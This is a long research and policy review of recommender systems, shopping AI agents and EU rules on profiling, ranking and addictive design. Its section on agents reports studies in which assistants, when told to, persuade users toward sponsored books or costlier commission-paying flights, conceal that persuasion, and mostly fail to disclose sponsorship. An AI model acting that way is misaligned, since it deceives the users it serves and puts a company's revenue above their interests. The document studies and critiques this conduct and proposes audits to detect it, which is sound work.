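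Most participants called the manipulative assistants helpful. In the shopping situations, 13% of those who used the basic version and 29% of those who used the version with tactics mentioned signs of a hidden motive. The researchers did not ask about this directly, so more people may have suspected one. The products had no brand names, and participants were choosing for an imaginary user, which probably made them easier to sway than people spending their own money.

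The experiments by Salvi and colleagues came closer to real shopping. In early 2026, 2,012 regular ebook readers each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, believing they would receive it. The researchers marked a random fifth of the books on offer as sponsored. Participants used either a search engine or an assistant running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Those who noticed bias named the books they thought the system had promoted. The detection score in the table is the average share of these answers that were correct, with a zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

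| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that lists sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant that shows sponsored books first but describes all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

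Chance would produce sponsored choices about 20% of the time, so moving a book to the top did little, and switching from search to conversation added little. Instructing the models to persuade had a much larger effect. The five models were about equally persuasive. They rarely invented facts, but they wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book and often attached warnings to the others. Conversations with more of these warnings ended in a sponsored choice more often, although this is only a correlation.

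Participants could then swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the versions, and Salvi and colleagues conclude that the assistants had produced real conviction. But roughly two thirds of participants took the dollar, even though the average title cost $7.40. Most of them evidently did not care much which book they had picked, and an assistant might be less able to change a choice that mattered to them.

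After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of participants who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept a book. The rest stood by a choice the assistant had influenced. This is some evidence that they endorsed it, but not that they would have picked the same book without persuasion.

The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% with labels was too small to distinguish from chance. The labelled version also ran about two weeks after the unlabelled one, so the comparison is weaker than the others. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade did reduce persuasion in conversations about public policy. Labelling the chatbot as AI added little information, since 98% of participants without the label also knew they were talking to a chatbot.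 A "Sponsored" tag has a similar weakness, because it describes the product but doesn't disclose that the assistant's arguments are one-sided, which the shopper needs to know.

### What agents choose when they shop

An AI agent that shops on its own may be harder to persuade than a person, but it has its own preferences. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and randomly varied the position, price, ratings and labels of its products. They then let Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash buy from it.

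A product's position strongly affected whether the agents chose it, as it does with people. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was near the middle of the top row. Moving a product from the second row to the first offset roughly a doubling of its price for Claude and GPT-4.1, but an increase of only about 17% for Gemini. Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced the effect, and it persisted when they received a plain text list instead of a web page.

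The table shows how labels changed the chance that an agent would buy a product which it would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

| Agent | "Sponsored" label | "Overall Pick" label from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.9% | 24.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.9% | 42.6% |

All three agents were slightly less likely to choose advertised products and much more likely to choose products the shop endorsed. Those endorsements are only as reliable as the shop, which may have its own reasons for endorsing a product. Advertising labels also have little effect on some models. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), where models chose between software tools, a "Sponsored" label reduced the rate at which DeepSeek-V3 chose the more heavily promoted tool by only three points.

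Sellers can also influence agents through product descriptions. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured this influence in money. They offered a model two equivalent products, added a sentence of praise to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. They ran 113,472 trials with seven models. At equal prices, six of the sentences tested looked similarly powerful, because with each one the models chose the praised product at least 95% of the time. But the price increase needed to cancel their effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

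Some of this influence may be reasonable, since a claim that 100,000 people bought a product is informative if true. But one of the strongest effects came from writing "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" instead of "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", which states the same fact.

Many of these models are now old, and newer ones may not have the same weaknesses. Position bias seems to depend on the model and its settings. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five models with data on human shoppers. The agents looked at more products than people did, and a low rank counted less against a product. They tended to overlook products in the middle of a list, but every model with this tendency showed less of it at higher reasoning effort. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) used a task with 48 songs and likewise found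 less position bias in most models than in people.

Claims of popularity are a more persistent problem. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), whose tests included Gemini 3 Pro, reports that adding a claim such as "Sold 50k+ units" to a worse product cut accuracy in shopping tasks by 18.5 to 24.5 points. None of this evidence shows how the newest agents behave in real shops, and Allouah and colleagues found that a model update alone can drastically change which products sell.

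### When the company wants something else

The shopping agents in these tests were not told to favour anyone but the customer. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, asked 23 models to help people book flights and suggested, but did not require, that the models prioritise airlines that paid the company a commission. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as an otherwise equal one.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of cases, GPT-5.1 in about 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor, although the flights and prices were the same for both groups.

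A model can act in the user's interest in one respect but not another. Claude 4.5 Opus favored the sponsor less often than most models, but in the disclosure test it failed to mention the sponsorship 98% of the time. Li's mild commercial instruction had no effect on a newer model, but that model was only choosing questions, so the two results do not show that newer models act more in the user's interest.

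### Does delegation extend autonomy?

People have always delegated choices to accountants, travel agents and friends without losing their autonomy. Someone who tells an agent to find the cheapest direct flight that arrives before six has decided what matters and saved an afternoon of searching. The agent can also compare several shops without getting tired, whereas a single platform has an incentive to keep users on its own site. Nora, who lost two hours to her video app, could ask an agent at breakfast to choose ten minutes of videos for the evening and avoid the feed that kept her up.

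Some evidence suggests that agents protect people from bad influences. In *The Illusion of Choice*, researchers corrupted the sources and instructions of a system that supplied evidence for decisions. Human participants' accuracy fell by up to 50 percentage points, while the accuracy of agents deciding for them fell by up to 28. According to *Artificial Shoppers*, delegation also removes the distortion caused by side-by-side comparisons, because the user never sees them.

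The opposing view is that delegation hides manipulation from the user. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, asks whether an assistant recommends a hotel because it is best for the traveller or because the hotel pays for every mention. If a dubious advertisement misleads an agent into a purchase, the user sees only the purchase and a plausible explanation for it, whereas if she had been browsing herself, she would at least have known the advertisement was there.

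The accounts of manipulation fit this case awkwardly. A seller who writes "chosen by over 100,000 customers" to sway an agent exploits a weakness in the software without involving the customer's own judgement. It may be more accurate to say that the seller has misled the customer's representative, as someone might mislead her accountant. She still ends up with something she would not have chosen, and she is less likely to find out.

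Which view is right depends partly on the purchase. Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues, all Spotify employees, argue in *Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026) that delegation works best when people can state their preferences in advance, someone can check the result, and a mistake would do little harm. Reordering printer paper meets all three conditions. Buying a present for a sister meets neither of the first two, because people often discover what they want by looking. An agent that skips the looking would act on a preference its user had not yet formed.

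The case for delegation also assumes that the agent is loyal, which takes more than good intentions. Sun gives the example of someone who asks for "a reliable laptop for work". An agent might follow her instruction by buying the cheapest machine with decent reviews, but ignore her unstated wish for a light one. A loyal agent would therefore have to ask what else she wants.

### How to test an agent's loyalty

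At a minimum, a loyal agent would choose according to the user's goals, give no weight to what the company earns, and keep the user's secrets. The simplest test is to switch which product is sponsored. Researchers could give an agent the same 1,000 tasks twice, with one product sponsored the first time and its rival the second. If the agent picked the first product 60% of the time when it was sponsored and 45% when its rival was, switching the sponsorship would have changed that product's share by 15 percentage points. Researchers can test for position bias in the same way by shuffling the order of products. The method of Buecheler and colleagues can measure how much more of the user's money an agent would spend because a seller reworded a fact.

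Auditors need to check the whole conversation, not just the final recommendation, and consider what the agent never asked. In Li's experiment, a language model reviewed 20 of the conversations with slanted questions and found every recommendation consistent with what the shopper had said, although at least five were clearly worse for her than the alternative. When the same model assessed whether the questions had covered the important differences, it flagged the problem in all 20.

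Confidentiality may be the hardest requirement to meet. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) found that a seller could infer from an agent's conversation alone how much its user was willing to pay, almost dollar for dollar. They attribute the leak to delegation, because an agent that represents its user faithfully also reveals what the user is like. Telling the agent to keep quiet can't solve this, so Alavi and Nozari propose design changes that would trade some personalisation for more privacy.

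Outsiders can run many of these tests on a public model, but a company may give the model different instructions inside its own service. Salvi and colleagues therefore suggest independently auditing those instructions, or strictly separating the part of a system that recommends from the part that earns money from sponsors.

Tests with invented shoppers also cannot show whether real users get what they want. To check this, before a purchase goes through, a company could show a small random sample of users the options their agent rejected and let them choose again. If users often switched, the agent would be serving them badly, whatever the cause. The list of rejected options would have to come from someone other than the agent, since a disloyal agent could leave out the options most likely to change the user's mind.

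## Which laws give users information and a choice of ranking, and do people use them?

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets a minimum for what platforms must tell users about a ranking and which settings they must offer. For most of their history, platforms decided both for themselves. The rules on platforms mostly exempt small firms, broadly those with fewer than 50 staff. The strictest rules apply only to "very large" platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or about a tenth of its population. According to the accounting firm KPMG, 17 platforms and two search engines qualified in 2023, and six more platforms in 2024.

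### What Articles 27 and 38 require

Article 27 covers all but the smallest platforms. It requires them to explain the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, "in plain and intelligible language" (Council of the EU, 2022). They must name at least the most significant criteria and give reasons for their relative importance. A video app could state that viewing time matters most because it best predicts what people will enjoy. The article does not require the company to publish how much weight it gives each criterion, so users may never learn, for instance, that a share counts ten times as much as a like.

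Platforms must also disclose any options for changing the main parameters. If a platform offers several rankings, users must be able to switch between them at any time, using a control that is "directly and easily accessible" from the part of the app where the ranking appears. But a platform with only one ranking can comply with Article 27 without adding another.

Article 38 closes this gap for very large platforms by requiring them to offer, for each of their recommender systems, at least one option "which is not based on profiling". Profiling means the automated use of personal data to infer or predict someone's characteristics or interests. Instagram, for example, ranks its home page and its short videos separately, so it must offer such an option for both. A legal analysis, *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), argues that the article also entitles users to turn off profiled advertising,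 since recommender systems select advertisements too.

The Digital Services Act lets platforms keep a feed based on profiling as the default. Christel Schaldemose, the European Parliament's lead negotiator, proposed keeping personalisation off unless people asked for it, but this was rejected, according to *The effect of the Digital Services Act (DSA) on recommender systems*.

### How platforms built the option

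Platforms have interpreted Article 38 in different ways. The table draws on Digital Watch's *TikTok adapts to EU regulations*, The Morung Express' *New EU law lets social media users opt out*, and a guide by the Finnish innovation fund Sitra, *How to turn off recommendation algorithms on the main social media platforms*.

| Platform | What people see without profiling | How they choose it |
|---|---|---|
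| Facebook | Friends' posts, newest first | A separate "Feeds" tab |
| TikTok | Videos that are popular locally and worldwide | A lasting switch in the settings |
| LinkedIn | Contacts' posts, newest first | A menu for one visit, or a lasting setting |
| YouTube | No recommendations on the home page | Turning off the watch history |

Sitra gave LinkedIn five out of five for usability and found that it was the only platform to offer both a temporary and a lasting choice. When Instagram brought back its chronological feed in 2022, users had to select it each time, according to The Next Web's *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*.

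The digital rights network EDRi complains in *Judge in the Bits of Freedom vs. Meta lawsuit* that Meta hid the feed that isn't based on profiling behind a logo, and that people who chose it lost direct access to features such as private messages. Meta earns more from a feed that holds people's attention, so it has little reason to make the alternative attractive.

### A Dutch court orders a lasting choice

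In September 2025 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over these designs. It used a fast-track procedure because the Netherlands had a parliamentary election on 29 October. The Amsterdam District Court ruled on 2 October that Meta was breaching Articles 27 and 38.

*Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) reports the court's reasoning that someone who selects an unprofiled feed has made a deliberate choice, which she doesn't withdraw by closing the app or moving to another part of it. In the court's view, making her choose "again and again" causes "choice fatigue" and infringes her autonomy. The court therefore ordered Meta to keep a Dutch user's choice until the user changes it. Meta also had to make the option easy to reach on Facebook's home page, on Instagram's home page for Android phones, and in the short-video sections of both platforms.

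The court gave Meta two weeks to comply, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. Meta replied that the changes would take six to twelve months. On 28 October, the day before the election, an appeal court suspended the order until the end of the year, so the old design was still in place when the Dutch voted. Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling.

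On 10 March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days of delay. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. Meta had by then dropped its objections to the finding that it broke the law, though it plans to contest that finding in full proceedings.

Bits of Freedom lost on some other points. It argued that many people would not realise that a small "v" beside "For You" on Instagram opens a menu. The judges thought the symbol was common enough for users to understand, but they cited no user tests. They also did not rule on the loss of features, because Bits of Freedom had made no legal claim about it.

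The victory is provisional because Meta has appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. The order also protects only users in the Netherlands. In April 2025 a group of organisations including Germany's Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025) had made a similar complaint to the Irish regulator, which supervises Meta because the company's European headquarters are in Dublin. Meta maintains that regulators, not national courts, should handle the matter. But Fabbri points out that the European Commission has issued no guidance on how platforms should design these controls.

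### What the official auditors checked

Very large platforms must pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which covered August 2023 to June 2024.

The accounting firm EY inspected Facebook and Instagram and found the choice of feed "directly and easily accessible", as Article 27 requires. In 2025, the Dutch court reached the opposite conclusion about several parts of the same apps. Meta may have changed the designs in the meantime, but the disagreement also suggests that an auditor can confirm that a control exists without checking how easily an ordinary user would find it.

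For YouTube, EY compared recommendations before and after changing the options and concluded that the options had an effect, but the published audit doesn't include the size of that effect. KPMG, which audited TikTok, said it couldn't establish whether the options had worked throughout the period because TikTok kept changing its recommender. TikTok received a negative conclusion, while YouTube and Meta received positive ones on similarly limited evidence. An auditor that admits what it can't verify may therefore make its client look worse than a less careful auditor would.

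None of these checks shows that a feed offered as unprofiled is free of profiling. Researchers could test this with automated accounts that follow the same people but watch different things. If the accounts' unprofiled feeds differed by more than chance would explain, the system would probably be using what the accounts watched.

Explanations also need checking, because relying on a false one leaves users worse informed than having none. Solarova and colleagues cite a study in which TikTok explained 34% of the videos shown to certain accounts with "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented.

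### What a feed without profiling changes

TikTok's unprofiled feed removes one of the most worrying kinds of influence, in which a system adapts to a weakness it has detected in one person. For example, a teenager who scrolls more slowly when she is anxious should no longer get diet videos for that reason.

But Article 38 doesn't require a platform to stop ranking by engagement. A list of popular videos still depends on what other people watched, and the MusicLab experiment showed that early luck can determine what becomes popular. A chronological list favours accounts that post constantly. Platforms can also leave endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications unchanged. The list of accounts a person follows can stay the same too, and on X that list reflected years of the algorithm's suggestions.

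The experiments on Facebook and X suggest that switching to a chronological feed has benefits, such as less incivility or more news, and drawbacks, such as more untrustworthy sources. Facebook users with the chronological feed also spent less time on the platform, and Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, has said that engagement falls by half without the algorithm. Spending less time might be the main attraction for someone like Nora.

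A more basic limitation is that the law only lets people refuse personalisation. Someone might be happy for a platform to use her data if it looked for posts she would later be glad to have read, instead of posts that keep her scrolling. Article 38 gives her no right to such a feed, so she has to accept personalisation on the company's terms or do without it.

### Rules in China, the United States and Australia

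China introduced rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022. *Recommender Systems and Autonomy*, by Djeffal, Hitrova and Magrani, describes them as a push for more user control, limits on data and greater transparency. Services must either offer an option that does not target users' personal characteristics or give users a convenient way to switch off algorithmic recommendation. Users can also delete the labels a service has attached to them.

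This right covers services of any size, so on paper it is broader than Article 38. But the same rules require companies to promote "mainstream" values, which the state defines. A Chinese user who turns off personalisation may stop getting recommendations based on the company's profile of her, but the government still influences what she sees.

In the United States, senators introduced the Filter Bubble Transparency Act in 2019 and again in 2021, but Congress did not pass it either time. The bill would have made large platforms offer a ranking that used only data people had expressly supplied for that purpose, such as search terms or the accounts they follow, and not their browsing history. This standard is clearer than the one in Article 38 of the DSA. Solarova and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed threshold for when a system counts as profiling someone, so it can be hard to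 tell whether a feed complies with that article.

An Australian bill would instead require platforms to prompt users with the choice, The Next Web reports. Any default decides for people who never open their settings, which a prompt avoids. The prompt's wording would matter a great deal, since experiments with dark patterns show how easily a company can make one answer more tiresome than the other.

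### The Digital Markets Act and biased ranking

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) deals with a different problem, platforms that rank their own products above better ones. It applies to "gatekeepers", large companies that other businesses depend on to reach customers. Article 6(5) forbids them to rank their own products and services more favourably than similar ones from other companies.

Franck and Peitz distinguish two kinds of platform power. A hotel booking website has information power because travellers notice and compare hotels in the order it chooses. It has intermediation power if hotels can't easily reach those travellers any other way. A platform with both has what they call recommendation power, because it can steer customers while deciding which businesses those customers see.

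The DMA limits only some uses of this power. Article 6(5) bans self-preferencing, other provisions impose duties on data and transparency, and Article 13 bars gatekeepers from using a recommender's design to evade their obligations. But gatekeepers have no general duty to recommend what an independent adviser would. If a video platform ranks all clips by expected viewing time and doesn't favour its own, Article 6(5) offers no remedy to a viewer who regrets the time she spent watching.

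Enforcement is also difficult because companies continuously adjust their rankings. Franck and Peitz note that outsiders often can't tell whether an item is prominent because of relevance, payment or self-preferencing. This problem also limited the study of Amazon's own brands.

The DMA has given users one new choice about personal data. After finding Meta in breach of the law in April 2025, the European Commission (2025) announced that Meta would let people in the EU choose to share less data and see advertisements that are less personalised from January 2026. This choice does not affect how Meta ranks friends' posts.

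### Letting outside services rank the posts

While the law was still a draft, the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 proposed a more radical remedy in *EU regulation of recommender systems in the Digital Services Act*. It wanted to separate hosting from curation. Facebook would still store posts and run accounts, but users could ask a newspaper, a charity or a rival company to rank their feeds. Unlike Article 38, this could give them a personalised feed with a different aim from Facebook's.

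Bluesky's custom feeds already work partly in this way. Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile posts on X, which shows that an outsider can reorder a feed without the company's help. However, the extension could work only with posts that X had already selected.

Privacy is the hardest objection to answer. To rank a feed well, an outside service might need to read posts that a user's friends shared only with people they know, and the user can't consent on their behalf. The service could rank only public posts, but that would leave out much of what people value on Facebook. It could also run on the user's own phone and send nothing back, but that would limit the size of the model it can use.

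Cost is a problem too. An outside service with a million users, each visiting ten times a day, would have to score 15 billion posts a day if it scored 1,500 candidate posts separately at each visit. A service funded by advertising would soon have the same reasons as the platform to maximise viewing, while one that charged a subscription would mainly serve people who could afford it.

Both objections are much weaker for a feed that is the same for all its subscribers, such as a science magazine's daily selection of public posts. The magazine scores each post once and needs no data about its readers. Lawmakers could sensibly start by requiring platforms to let people use such a feed as their home page. Fully personalised outside ranking should wait until somebody has shown that it can protect the friends.

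### Do people use the choice?

No platform appears to have published the share of its EU users who choose a feed not based on profiling. The European Commission doesn't seem to have this figure, since in August 2025 it invited bids for research into, among other things, how often people switch.

Use of other optional tools is mostly low. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) reports that 2.62 million people in the EU were filtering keywords or hashtags on TikTok in March 2025. A very large platform has at least 45 million monthly users there, so this is at most about 6% of TikTok's users. Company documents released in American lawsuits show that often fewer than 2% of minors used optional safety tools such as time limits. Meta correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional reminder to take a break. Evidence at a 2026 trial put its use at 1.8% of accounts, according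 to the Australian broadcaster SBS.

Those tools restrict what people can do, so they may appeal less than a different feed. Gauthier and colleagues surveyed active X users in 2023 and found that 24% normally used the chronological feed. The respondents volunteered for the study and may not be typical, but the figure suggests that a feed without personalised ranking can attract more than a tiny minority.

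Opinion polls suggest a much larger demand. In a 2024 YouGov poll for the campaign group People vs Big Tech, 61% of EU citizens wanted platforms to turn off recommenders based on profiling. Agreeing with that in a survey is easy, and some of those people would probably miss their personalised feeds. But low use would not show that people who don't use the option prefer profiling, since many may not know about it or may have given up after the app kept resetting it.

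The evidence on giving users information is not much more encouraging. Djeffal and colleagues cite research in which people who knew that algorithms selected what they saw remained confident of their autonomy and did not adjust for the influence. Warnings can help if they appear when people are making a choice, as the alerts beside biased search results did. Article 27 instead puts the explanation in the terms and conditions, which few people open before watching a video. The main readers of the explanation are likely to be journalists, researchers and regulators, who can check whether it matches the company's system.

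The rules are therefore worth having, but they are unlikely to change what most people see. A right that 3% of users exercise can still matter greatly to those people. But a regulator would be wrong to assume that everyone else has chosen the profiled feed just because the option exists.

Meta may already have the data to measure how much a better design helps. When it changed its apps in January 2026, about 4% of users kept the old version until mid-March because of technical problems. If, for example, 6% of people with the new controls chose the unprofiled feed, compared with 2% of people with the old ones, the redesign would seem to have tripled the feed's use, though 94% of those with the new controls would still have kept the default. The two groups may differ, for instance if the bugs mostly affected older phones, so Meta should also compare each group with its own behaviour in December.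 It could then ask the people who switched whether they were glad they had, and check how many still used the unprofiled feed in the summer.

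## Which laws restrict manipulative and addictive design, and how are they enforced?

Unlike a right to switch feeds, which helps only the people who use it, a ban on a manipulative design also protects people who never open their settings. But somebody first has to prove that the design manipulates users or puts them at risk, and how hard that is depends on the law.

### Three tests in EU law

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. It gives three examples: making one option more prominent than another, asking people again after they have already chosen, and making a service harder to leave than to join. A regulator has to show how the design affects people's ability to choose, but doesn't have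 to prove intent or harm.

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act doesn't apply to practices covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's general law on unfair selling since 2005, such as a false "only one left" label. It also doesn't apply to practices covered by the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, such as a misleading request for personal data. These exceptions leave Article 25 fairly narrow, but the European Commission used it in December 2025 when it fined X €120 million, partly because anyone could buy the blue tick that users took as a sign of a verified account.

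Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act apply only to very large platforms. Article 34 requires them to assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, and to consider how their recommender systems contribute to those risks. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. To enforce these duties, a regulator has to show that the assessment or the measures were inadequate. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that the term "addictive design" does not appear in the Act, so cases about it depend on these general duties.

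Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. It also bans systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Both bans also cover unintended effects on behaviour, but the regulator must show that significant harm resulted or was reasonably likely. For manipulative techniques, it must also show that people made a decision they would not otherwise have made.

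| Rule | What a regulator must prove | Role of harm | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | The interface deceives, manipulates or materially impairs free choice, and the exceptions don't apply | None | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | The company assessed a serious risk badly or did too little about it | A foreseeable risk is enough | 6% of worldwide turnover |
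| AI Act, Article 5 | An AI system manipulated people or exploited a listed vulnerability, and this materially distorted their behaviour | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

A video app might learn to show a teenager diet videos on evenings when she is anxious, even though nobody at the company planned it. Under Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act, the company would be at fault if it had never checked whether its ranking did such things. Under the AI Act, her age is a listed vulnerability, but the regulator would have to link the videos to significant harm. The case would be harder still if the viewer were an adult, because an anxious mood is not a listed vulnerability. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act is an uncertain basis in either case, since lawyers could dispute whether the choice of videos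 is part of the interface.

### The Commission's findings against TikTok and Meta

The Commission has already obtained one binding commitment on compulsive use. TikTok Lite, a smaller version of the app, let people earn points by watching videos and exchange them for rewards. TikTok agreed to withdraw the programme from the EU, and the Commission made that commitment binding in August 2024.

The Commission has reached only preliminary findings in its cases against the main app. The company can inspect the files and reply before any decision.

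The first findings, issued on 6 February 2026, concerned TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommender. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the company had not properly assessed how these features could harm users, and had disregarded signs of compulsive use such as how long minors spent on the app at night. The Commission also thought that TikTok's time limits were too easy to dismiss, and that parents needed too much time and skill to use its parental controls. It suggested disabling endless scrolling "over time", adding effective breaks and changing the recommender.

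Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that a TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion.

In July the Commission made separate preliminary findings about minors, which concerned privacy and safety more than ranking. One problem was that adults could view minors' accounts, according to ABC News' *EU finds TikTok violates digital rule book* (2026).

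The Commission's findings of 6 November again concerned TikTok's recommender. The more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the "For You" feed recommends, and the Commission considers this harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The alleged harm of these "rabbit holes" comes from seeing such videos one after another, even if each is harmless on its own and within TikTok's rules.

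TikTok had recognised this risk in its own report for 2025. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that the company uses "dispersion" models to avoid recommending a run of similar videos on sensitive themes, but does not disclose how much repetition it allows. TikTok rated the risk "medium-high" before its safeguards and "medium" after them. Its evidence for the lower rating includes the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion applies to videos that TikTok permits, so the number removed can't show whether users still get several sad videos in a row. TikTok also reports how many people use tools such as keyword filters, but not what the tools achieve.

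If Isola is right, the Commission could win this part of the case by showing that TikTok claimed to have reduced a risk but did not measure whether it had. It would not have to prove that the feed made anyone depressed.

On 10 July 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's Instagram and Facebook breached the same articles as in its February findings against TikTok, through much the same features. It asked for more than it had in the TikTok case, saying that Meta should turn off autoplay and endless scrolling by default and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented" (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). A separate investigation into rabbit holes on Meta's platforms was still open then.

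Final decisions could take a long time. In the case against X, about 17 months passed between the preliminary findings and the fine. At that pace, a decision on TikTok's addictive design would come in July 2027 and one on Meta's in December 2027, and the companies could then appeal.

They would have a serious argument. In Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), Julian Morgan points out that an authority may punish a company only under a rule that made clear what the company had to do. Articles 34 and 35 do not mention autoplay or endless scrolling, and a company could hardly have deduced from them that autoplay must be off by default. The Commission could have issued guidelines first, as it did for the protection of minors, but it chose not to. Morgan suspects that the Commission means the findings to open a negotiation over voluntary changes.

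The objection applies more strongly to the redesign than to the rest of the case. Article 34 requires companies to examine their recommender systems, and Article 35 lists changes to design and recommenders among the possible measures. A company that ignored its own data on minors' use at night could not easily claim it had no way of knowing such data mattered.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

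On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Each country writes its own version of a directive into national law, whereas the new act would apply directly in all 27 member states. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on the act, and may change it. Under the current text, the rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force.

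Article 10 of the Digital Fairness Act would prohibit interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) finds the wording similar to Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but Article 10 would apply to every business with an online interface. Article 25 covers only "online platforms", which excludes Netflix, for example, because it doesn't host posts or videos from its users. Article 10 would also cover the consumer practices that Article 25 leaves out.

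An annex described in *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) would ban ten designs in all circumstances, including false claims of low stock, pre-ticked add-ons, nagging pop-ups, fake notifications and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. A regulator would not need to show that one of these designs had influenced anybody. The Commission could add designs to the list without a new law. This would help it keep up with companies' new tricks, but would also let it extend an outright ban without a legislative vote.

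Article 3(3) matters more for feeds. It makes clear that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision", the kind of decision consumer law protects. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes this as writing an existing interpretation into the law. Nora bought nothing during her two hours on the video app, but under this rule a design that manipulated her into staying could still be an unfair commercial practice.

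Sibony and colleagues also welcome the proposal's broader idea of vulnerability, which can come from someone's circumstances as well as from age or disability. An adult who has just lost a job might therefore count as vulnerable for a while.

Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and certain interactions with AI. Companies would have to let people switch these features off. The article applies whether a company designed a feature to encourage such use or could reasonably have foreseen that it would, so a regulator would not need to prove intent.

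The proposal also contains rules on AI agents that act for consumers, but Sibony and colleagues leave open whether these would protect people well enough. Article 10 alone might not, because it prohibits deceiving consumers through an interface. A seller who words a product description to sway a shopping agent may influence only the software, without the customer ever seeing the description.

The Commission could itself investigate infringements that affect consumers across much of the EU and fine the companies responsible up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. In cross-border cases, national authorities would have to be able to impose fines of at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned.

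Apple, Google, TikTok and others opposed the act before its text existed, arguing in the public consultation that existing EU law already addresses these harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. Their argument is partly true of deceptive design, since the old directive already bans many misleading practices. It is less convincing for endless scrolling, which deceives nobody and which the Commission can currently challenge only through vague duties that apply to about two dozen companies.

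### An off switch, or off by default?

The main dispute over Article 17 is whether companies should have to turn off attention-maximising features by default or users should have to do it themselves. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at EDRi, reports in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the Commission considered the first option but rejected it, partly out of concern about disrupting business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal compares the result to cookie banners, which gave people a legal right and then wore them out with confusing choices. Companies might also argue in their defence that a feature didn't manipulate anyone who could have turned it off.

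In the consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted addictive features to be off by default. This is weak evidence of public opinion because respondents chose to take part and the figure excludes everyone who opposed action.

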